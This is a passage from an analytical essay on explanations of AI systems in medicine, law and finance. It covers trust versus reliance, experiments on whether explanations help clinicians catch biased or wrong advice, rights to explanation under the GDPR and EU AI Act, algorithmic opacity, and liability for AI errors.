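Mukundan and colleagues express the general point in a formula. Let *o* stand for everything the records contain and *z* for something they leave out, such as whether a patient would have died at home:

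p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The records can determine p(o), how often each combination of recorded facts occurs, but not q(z | o), the probability of the missing fact given the recorded ones. Without further assumptions, any *q* fits the records equally well, whether it implies that 5% or 50% of the asthma patients would have died at home.

A different kind of evidence can settle such a question. If a city records 1,000 cases of a disease, doctors may have detected half of 2,000 infections or a tenth of 10,000. Counting cases for another year won't show which is right, but testing a random sample of residents will. For the pneumonia patients, the equivalent would be an experiment that sent some people with asthma home, which no ethics committee should allow. The doctors didn't need that experiment, because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treat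 such patients urgently.

People therefore needed both a rule they could read and the medical knowledge to recognise that something was wrong with it. An engineer who completely understood the network's mechanism but knew no medicine might have found the asthma rule and thought it a useful discovery. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a related argument that two scientific models can both predict a phenomenon perfectly even though only one of them is organised as the phenomenon is, and that neither their accuracy nor faithful explanations of their outputs will reveal which one it is.

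### Errors too rare or strange to count

Suppose a hospital gives a software agent access to its patient records and wants to be sure that the agent will wipe them less than once in ten million tasks. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 30 million tasks without an accident. It would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete anything and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. An engineer can check both by reading ordinary code that people wrote, without interpreting the model's weights.

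Permission settings can't stop a model from giving bad advice, but some knowledge of its inner workings could help testers choose which cases to try. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, compares judging experts by their past accuracy with examining what makes them accurate, and suggests that the second approach better shows how far their expertise extends. The research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is a small example. It suggested errors that a tester might not have thought to look for, though the tester would still have to give the model sums to find out whether it makes them.

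Nobody has knowledge of this kind for most of what large language models do. Theories about mechanisms can also be wrong, as the theory behind radical mastectomy was. Mukundan and colleagues would therefore let an institution use a model only for what the evidence supports. Their example is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible signs there, and the program performed well against the judgement of eye specialists, so there is both a good record and a reason to expect it to continue. But this evidence covers only finding the disease in photographs. A clinic that wanted the program to decide who needs treatment would have to test that separately, with its own patients and cameras.

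## Trust in AI systems, and what explanations do to it

A hospital may have good evidence that a program can detect eye disease in photographs, but its doctors may still believe the program too readily or ignore it. Many philosophers think trust is the wrong attitude towards software, although people usually describe the right attitude as trust. The philosophers' reasons are relevant to how far a language model resembles a professional.

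### Relying on a shelf and trusting a friend

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as reliance on someone's goodwill. A friend who repeats a secret betrays that trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could supposedly use him as a clock, were relying only on his regular habits. Baier pointed out that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

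*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example from Katherine Hawley. If a shelf gives way and a vase breaks, the owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the shelf. Hawley explains the difference by commitment. Trusting someone to do something means believing that she is committed to doing it and relying on her to keep that commitment. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to keep it. Neither attitude makes sense without a commitment. Suppose a colleague usually brings too much lunch and you eat what she leaves. If she finishes it herself one day, you go hungry, but she has done nothing wrong because she never committed to feeding you.

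Hawley's account suits professionals better than Baier's. A patient can trust her surgeon without thinking he is fond of her. The surgeon took on commitments when he accepted her as a patient, and she can complain if he breaks them.

### Whether anyone can trust a language model

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. When one person trusts another, she is confident that he will do something, believes he is able to do it, and is vulnerable if he doesn't. A passenger in a driverless taxi can meet all three conditions. But trust also requires that he could betray her, and that she expects him to act out of goodwill or because he owes it to her. Ryan thinks AI can't meet these last conditions because it feels nothing and nobody can hold it responsible.

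A good record is not enough to justify trust. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him while the penalties last, but they would be unwise to trust him. Some philosophers hold that trust is just a rational prediction of what someone will do. Ryan replies that on this view the women could trust their boss, so the view describes reliance rather than trust.

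Ryan wrote about software built for specific tasks and described its apparent emotions as pre-programmed responses. Nobody wrote a language model's kind words in advance, but this doesn't show that the model has any goodwill. It can also produce the sentence "I promise to check your allergies", but it has no job or reputation to lose if it fails to check them. Reliance therefore seems to be the fitting attitude on Hawley's account as well as Baier's. Calling the model an intelligence wouldn't change this, because an intelligent person, such as a successful swindler, may have no goodwill towards you either.

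Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan criticises, thinks people may have a kind of "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. The two could agree about what people feel and still disagree about whether to encourage it. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the companies that make it.

### AI as an authority

A person can also accept a source's word without trusting it in this richer sense. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that someone is an epistemic authority for me if I can reasonably judge that she is more likely to reach the truth on some matter than I would be alone. Zagzebski adds that an authority's word should replace my own weighing of the evidence, not just add to it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 out of 100 cases correctly and a model gets 90 right. The doctor will get 90 right if she always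 follows the model, and fewer if she overrules it on hunches no better than her usual judgement.

This kind of authority requires competence but not goodwill, so a language model might have it. Marchal and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind call advanced models "epistemic agents" because they can pursue knowledge without constant direction and affect what people believe. They set aside whether a model has justified beliefs of its own. They want an agent to be competent, to make claims that people can check and, if wrong, disprove, and to behave as a conscientious inquirer would.

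Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, are more cautious. They point out that people depend on clocks and calculators because these are well designed and calibrated, and don't usually treat them as experts. The researchers still allow a language model limited authority over a task if the user understands what it can and can't do. For example, a researcher may let a model summarise articles she has chosen if she compares the summary with the originals and knows that the model hasn't checked whether the articles are true or whether she has missed any.

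The word "intelligence" could make a real difference to trust because it suggests that authority on one task extends to others. Lack and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans, which leads people to assume it is good at diagnosis in general. They call this the fallacy of composition. The same inference is often reasonable with a doctor, but somebody has to test a model on other diagnoses.

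### Trusting the people behind the system

Ryan thinks people who say they trust AI should instead trust the companies and individuals responsible for it. Someone bidding in an eBay auction relies on the website to work, but trusts the company to deal with fraud. Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar point about medicine in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many doctors prescribe a drug without knowing much about its trials, because they know the FDA approved it and other experts keep examining it. They could use a medical AI system on the same basis.

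Hawley herself doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers her with an account based on commitments. This account seems right for a company that signs a contract with a hospital and promises to report faults. The hospital can hold the company to its promise and has reason to feel let down if the company hides a fault.

However, even if a company is the kind of thing people can trust, it may not deserve their trust. *Before and beyond trust* discusses care.data, an abandoned English scheme to collect patients' records from family doctors. It argues that asking people for trust they doubt is justified can make them withdraw. If trust belongs with institutions, describing a model as an intelligence gives nobody a further reason to trust it, and may help a company deny responsibility for the model's errors.

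### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation is useful if it helps people accept good advice from software and reject bad advice. Many early experiments couldn't show whether explanations did this, because the software was so much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone spotted the fakes about 51% of the time, and the software 87%. People with the software's help managed about 75%, so they would have done better by always following its advice without reading the explanations.

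In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with software that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the software's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was either highlighting of the words in a review that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, a short argument that a researcher had written.

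On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its answers were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the three tasks.

The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the software was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The software was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. If explanations raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 on the 8, a person would on average gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8. The total would hardly change, even though the software's errors would mislead the person more often.

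The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the software's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong, perhaps because most people could see the mistakes themselves. People also liked explanations more than their own scores justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a researcher found the software's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from a satisfaction survey whether explanations were helping.

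Judging beer reviews online is very different from diagnosing patients, and the workers who did it were told the right answer after every review, which doctors seldom are. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

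| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit. But it gives a regulator little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard against a biased model.

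According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can correctly identify what a model used and still fail to warn anyone. The researchers who found the asthma rule could read it in words and had time to think about it, whereas a clinician with a marked X-ray has to work out what the marked area means and then decide that the software is wrong.

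A smaller experiment found little benefit from explanations even without a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

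Some studies that found benefits from explanations couldn't have detected whether explanations also lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases where the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept any advice would also have improved accuracy.

### Explanations in fluent prose

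Explanations from language models are much easier to read than marked X-rays, which may make them more persuasive. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

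Citing sources can mislead too. Yifan Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when it cited sources, even when the citations were random. Trust fell when people checked the citations, but few people may do so outside a laboratory. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked through to its sources. The rest didn't check the summary against those sources, though they didn't necessarily believe it.

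Expertise seems to offer some protection. Lack and colleagues also describe experiments in which Xu and colleagues gave lay people and family doctors several kinds of explanation for diagnoses of skin conditions, including some from language models. Lay people were more inclined to follow the software uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A persuasive explanation may therefore be riskier for a patient using a chatbot at home than for her doctor.

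Lack and colleagues propose an explanation for why people defer to AI systems, but report no experiment of their own. Many models show users a chain of thought or a summary of one, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". Lack and colleagues think this makes the software seem to reason. People don't defer to everyone who reasons, but many also assume that computers are objective and know more than they do, which makes software that seems to reason look worth obeying. In an earlier study, some participants who saw an AI explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

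Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for their reasons. This goes further than their evidence, since they concede that showing a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Following the recommendation would also stop a nurse from catching a wrong weight in the steps of a dose calculation, which she can do whether or not the chain of thought is faithful. Asking for reasons is riskier when the reader can't check the steps and takes their fluency as a sign that they are right.

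### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition for selling medical AI. They criticise programs such as LIME, which fit a simpler formula to an opaque system's outputs. The formula can't match the original system perfectly, or there would be no need for it to be opaque. Babic and colleagues say users get "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the system works.

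They also object that the explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation of nearly the same image, and even an expert may not know why. If the system harms someone, an investigator who follows the explanation may be led away from the real cause. They would prefer regulators to demand more clinical trials that show how a system performs when its users work with it. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what happens.

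*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, replies that an approximation can still be useful. It cites experiments by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing the input would change a model's output. A doctor who can do this knows something about the model, even if the explanation doesn't describe its actual calculations.

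An experiment by Senoner and colleagues also supports their view. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software marked the areas that had influenced its prediction than when it gave only the prediction. They became more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect and mostly didn't find it. The results may differ because a radiologist can see at once that a marked area contains no lesion, whereas someone judging a review learns less from seeing the word "delicious" highlighted.

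Hatherley and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that critics shouldn't hold software's explanations to a higher standard than people's, which are also often biased and encourage overconfidence. A doctor's colleagues can question her about her explanation and hold her to it later, but they can't do this with a marked X-ray. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge an experiment in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models, which had nothing worth explaining.

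The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues mainly oppose a legal requirement for explanations, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations sometimes help. A hospital may use explanations where an experiment has shown a benefit without regulators requiring them everywhere. Babic and colleagues make an exception for allocating scarce resources, such as dialysis machines. In those cases they would use a simple model that anyone can inspect from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients who are refused deserve to know the rules behind the decision.

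### Confidence that follows accuracy

Doctors who use AI need what researchers call calibrated reliance, which means their confidence in the software should rise and fall with its accuracy in the case at hand. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor is right in 80. The model's reported confidence is high in 80 cases, and it is right in 77 of them. Its confidence is low in the other 20, and it is right in only 13 of those, while the doctor would be right in 16. If she follows the model in the high-confidence cases and her own judgement in the rest, she will be right in 93 cases, more than either would be alone.

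This only works if the reported confidence reflects how likely the system is to be right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their software's confidence scores for the reviews before showing them to anyone. A language model's wording is a poor substitute for a score because, as *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* notes, models write confidently even when they are internally uncertain. The paper adds that clinicians often consult a model about problems outside their expertise, where they are least able to judge its answer. Unlike a colleague, who might question a doubtful plan, a model rarely challenges the doctor who consults it. The paper advises clinicians to ask how well the model does in that field of medicine, check whether its reasons support its conclusion, and compare its advice with an independent source.

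Software can also be designed to slow people down. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians wait 30 seconds for the model's recommendation, or record their own judgement before they see it. Recording a judgement first also improves second opinions between doctors. Doing so with a model would take extra time for every patient, including the many for whom the model is right, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

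None of this requires a doctor to trust the model in Baier's or Hawley's sense. She can depend on it heavily for one task and ignore it for another, as she would with a blood test that is accurate for adults but not for babies. A hospital could test whether its doctors are well calibrated by including some wrong advice in a set of practice cases. It should count separately how often the doctors accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because in a single score a gain in one can mask a loss in the other, as the beer reviews showed.

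## The reasons owed to people affected by a decision, and who answers for errors

If a bank's staff know when to rely on its software, more applicants will get the right answer. But an applicant who is correctly refused may still want to know why. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) uses "explanatory harm" for the injustice done to people who cannot question a decision about their job, liberty or health. Someone who cares only about accuracy would reply that wrong decisions are the real harm, and that explanations matter only if they help prevent them.

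### Why accuracy may not be enough

*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), by the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl, argues that people who make important decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. These require proper attention to the evidence about the person and to the reasons it provides. Suppose a parole board leaves its decisions to an opaque program that predicts reoffending correctly nine times in ten. The members don't know what the program responded to in a particular prisoner's file. If it relied on her brother's convictions, they have arguably not considered her own case, even if she would have reoffended.

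On this view, the board has failed the prisoner before she asks for an explanation, and a well-written letter afterwards won't correct that. But the duty can't require knowledge of every mechanism. A doctor who sends blood to a laboratory may not know how the analyser works, but nobody thinks she has neglected her patient, because she knows what the test measures and why it bears on the illness. The parole board lacks that kind of knowledge about its program. A board member who relies on instinct may lack it too, since he can be influenced by things he doesn't suspect. The duty is therefore also a reason to distrust unaided hunches about prisoners.

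Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, make a different argument about scarce medical resources, such as livers for transplant. They accept that accuracy matters, because a program that predicts survival well can help doctors do the most good with the livers they have. But they think a fair procedure also requires accountability, transparency and protection against bias, and that an opaque program threatens all three. They are criticizing London's comparison with aspirin and lithium, which works less well here because giving one patient aspirin doesn't usually deprive another, whereas giving one patient a liver may mean that another dies.

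The formula that the United States adopted in 2002 for ranking liver patients shows what a readable rule can offer. It is called MELD, and in its original form it was

score = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The three quantities come from blood tests, and a higher score means a more urgent case. Women on the waiting list were more likely than men to die before they got a liver. Part of the reason was creatinine, which comes from muscle and therefore tends to understate kidney trouble in women. If a woman's creatinine is 1.0 and an equally ill man's is 1.3, she scores about 2.5 points less than he does (9.57 × ln(1.3)). Anyone could calculate this because the formula was public. The death rates revealed the problem, but the formula helped researchers find a cause and correct it in a revised version, which now gives women extra points.

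This is a good argument for a readable rule when one exists that works nearly as well. It is weaker if an opaque program would save many more lives, because the people who would die under the readable rule have a complaint too. Rueda and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they also advise hospitals on when to adopt programs that nobody can explain.

Current procedures are not always transparent either. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) report that doctors who stop treatment they consider futile sometimes tell the family nothing more can be done when the main reason is cost. Some hospitals refer disputes to a committee, but critics say this merely passes the decision to more doctors. Prince and colleagues think AI could make such decisions more consistent, for example by identifying where the family and the doctors disagree.

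In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociologist's sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. A perfectly accurate system could lack legitimacy if people couldn't tell who set its rules or why it acted, so he calls opacity a "legitimacy defect". He cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them in terms they can follow.

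Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri would accept published principles that state what a system is for, short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. Review matters most, because people can be wrong to believe a decision is legitimate. They let others jump the photocopier queue when given an empty reason, and they might accept a machine's authority on equally poor grounds. A reviewer who can overturn the decision protects them better than a feeling that the process was fair.

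### An accurate scan and an accurate refusal of bail

Suppose a program correctly finds a tumour on a woman's scan, and another program leads a judge to refuse a man bail. Both programs have excellent records, and nobody can explain how either reached its result.

The woman mainly wants the program to be right. She and her doctor have the same aim, a biopsy can confirm the finding, and she can refuse treatment. Knowing which part of the scan prompted the warning would help the doctor, but the patient is hardly wronged if an accurate program can't give reasons.

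The man's interests conflict with those of the people detaining him, and he can't walk away. It is also hard to say what an accurate refusal would be. Suppose the program puts his risk of missing his trial at 30%, and the figure is right, so that 30 of every 100 such defendants would fail to appear. If the judge refuses bail to all of them, 70 people who would have turned up will go to jail. No amount of accuracy can determine whether a 30% risk justifies that. Nor can the man prove that he was one of the 70, because he will be in a cell on the day. (Prince and colleagues describe a similar problem in intensive care, where stopping a treatment because it is futile makes it more likely that the patient will die.)

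Each of the three arguments is therefore stronger for bail than for the scan. The judge has to consider this defendant's actions and ties, as well as what people like him tend to do. In England and Wales, the Bail Act 1976 requires courts to give reasons for refusing bail, so that the defendant can consider applying to another court. If the reason is that he has no fixed address, his lawyer can respond to it, whereas she could do little with a score alone.

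The difference, however, depends on how the software is used. If an insurer used the woman's scan to refuse to cover her, she would have much the same claim to reasons as the man in the cell. A rule based only on whether a program was "medical" would not account for this.

### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic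 involved".

Whether this amounted to a right to an explanation was long disputed. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) concluded that the GDPR contained no such legally binding right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the GDPR does contain one.

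The case concerned an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check hers.

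The Court of Justice took a different approach. It ruled that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. But a company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. (The 2017 paper that denied the right to an explanation had recommended explanations of this kind.)

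The word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful to how the decision was made. If the applicant's postcode had caused the refusal, a sensible letter about missed payments would not comply, whether a loan officer or a language model wrote it. The court's rejection of formulas and lists of steps shows that it wasn't asking for mechanistic understanding, even though the judgment mentions "the functioning of the mechanism".

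Even a true account of what would have changed the result can be selective. Under the bank's simple formula, the applicant with two missed payments would have got her loan if she had one fewer missed payment or an income of 40,000. A bank could mention only the income, which she can't easily change, and leave out a missed payment that it had recorded by mistake.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision merely by claiming a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

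The larger gap comes from the word "solely", and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that it leaves many types of automated decision outside these rules. In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the gap by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But a doctor's decision is probably still outside Article 22 if she considers a model's advice and then makes up her own mind.

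Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). On a natural reading, a loan officer could comply by explaining how much weight she gave the model's recommendation and what else she considered, and she might not have to explain why the model recommended refusing the loan.

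| | Which decisions | What the person can demand | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with serious effects | How the system used her data to reach the result | Faithful, in plain language |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same, where the exception is a contract or consent | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision | None by itself, but Article 15 supports it |
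| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mainly the decision-maker's reasons |

None of these provisions requires mechanistic understanding. They also treat the scan and the refusal of bail differently. The systems in Annex III include ones for law enforcement, the courts and access to essential services. Software that reads scans usually comes under Annex I, as a medical device, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. (A separate directive, not the GDPR, governs personal data in criminal cases.)

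It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone the part containing Article 86. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying the systems in Annex III as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. A company might therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The wording of Article 113 favours the customer, but a court may have to decide.

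American courts have sometimes wanted more of the calculation disclosed. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) cites a case about software that rated teachers, in which the judge thought the teachers couldn't defend their rights without the equations and source code. The paper calls this a constitutional right to explainability, which overstates the ruling. The 2017 Houston decision only let the teachers' claim go to trial, and the parties then settled. Because people had written the formula, disclosure would have let the teachers' experts recalculate the scores and find mistakes. Experts would learn much less from a language model's code and weights.

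### Secrecy that suits the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, focus more on organisations that choose to hide how they make decisions than on those that don't understand their own software. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others has different interests from theirs, and they can't easily see what that person does. For example, an estate agent who wants a quick sale may advise a client to accept a low offer. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and some private companies, make decisions as agents of the public in this sense, and can use secrecy to hide decisions that serve themselves.

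Such organisations often justify secrecy by saying that people would otherwise cheat. New York City gave this as one reason for not disclosing how its school admissions lottery works. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this danger arises only under quite narrow conditions: people must be able to change something the system measures, they must find it worthwhile to do so, and the change must improve their result without making them more deserving of it. A loan applicant can't change her age, for example, and if she starts paying her bills on time because she has learnt that it counts, she isn't cheating, since she has become a better risk.

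They are also sceptical about trade secrets. Secrecy can encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying work they didn't pay for. But a company needs secrecy much less if a city has already paid it to design a program for the city.

Cofone and Strandburg propose examining a system's errors. Suppose two insurers each use a program that decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. One program wrongly refuses 50 claims and wrongly pays 50, while the other wrongly refuses 90 and wrongly pays 10. They are equally accurate, but the second program's mistakes save its insurer money. Cofone and Strandburg would presume that an insurer should disclose more if its program's errors were lopsided like this or differed greatly between social groups, unless it could justify the pattern. Publishing the error rates wouldn't reveal how the program works or help anyone cheat.

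The insurer needs a chance to respond because lopsided errors can have a legitimate reason. A cancer-screening program, for example, should raise many false alarms if that is necessary to miss fewer cancers. The test also requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which is difficult when bail is refused or when nobody appeals a denied insurance claim. But it doesn't require understanding how the model works internally, so an organisation can't avoid the test by saying that its software is a black box. Cofone and Strandburg apply their argument to generative AI and agents as well as to older prediction software.

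### Who answers when a model is wrong

If a doctor gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient can ask the doctor what happened, sue, and complain to the medical board. The doctor will probably also feel ashamed. If a model chose the dose, other people and institutions have to explain the error and answer for it.

Questioning is partly possible, because hospital staff and the developer's engineers can answer for how they chose, tested and installed the model, and can rerun the case if they kept a record of it. The model can produce an apology, but that commits nobody to anything. Suing a large company may be easier than suing a doctor, since the company can afford to pay. A regulator can order the model off the market, and the developer can retrain it. If retraining works, it corrects every copy at once, whereas disciplining one doctor may do little to change the others.

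Shame is harder to replace. It makes people careful before anything goes wrong, as when a doctor rechecks a dose because she couldn't bear to harm someone. An AI company fears bad publicity, but one wrong dose among a million of its system's answers seldom makes the news.

Another danger is that the blame will fall on whoever is nearest to the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a hospital asks a doctor to approve 200 of a model's drafts in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she misses an error, the patient can sue her because she signed the draft, but her signature doesn't mean she had a real chance to catch it.

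### Products, persons and the word "intelligence"

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters when several companies contribute to one system.

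The ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court before anyone had proved anything, and no appeal court will review it, since the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The distinction between design and expression could also cause trouble in medicine. Failing to check users' ages looks like a design defect, but a sentence recommending a dangerous dose might count as expression.

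The EU has been more definite in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption. Opacity therefore counts against the maker to some extent, and the victim doesn't have to explain how the model works. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help CK or the applicant who was refused a loan.

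The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024 respectively that deny AI legal personhood, which rules out the idea that it could answer for its own errors. A California law in force since January 2026 deals with blame more directly by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Companies have been tempted by such arguments. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Critics of the "intelligence" label worry that it makes this kind of excuse sound more reasonable. People seldom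 blame a medical school for its graduates' mistakes, and a developer might likewise prefer that the public not blame it for its models' mistakes.

Supporters of licensing have a good reply to the charge that calling AI intelligent lets its makers avoid responsibility. They can argue that intelligence has never excused whoever is in charge. Owners often have to pay for damage their dogs do, and hospitals for the negligence of doctors they employ, though both dogs and doctors are intelligent. A licence could make it clearer who is responsible, because a company would have to apply for it and could lose it.

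Treating a generative AI model like a doctor could make it harder for injured patients to win compensation. To win a malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that her doctor fell below the standard of a competent professional, whereas the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. If courts judged a model as they judge a doctor, a patient might lose a case that she would have won against the maker of a faulty pacemaker. Classifying the model as a device doesn't always help her, though, because the US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against device makers. Her chances may therefore depend less on whether a statute classifies the model as a device or an intelligence than on the statute's rules for compensation.

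## How regulators combine evidence of performance with demands for understanding

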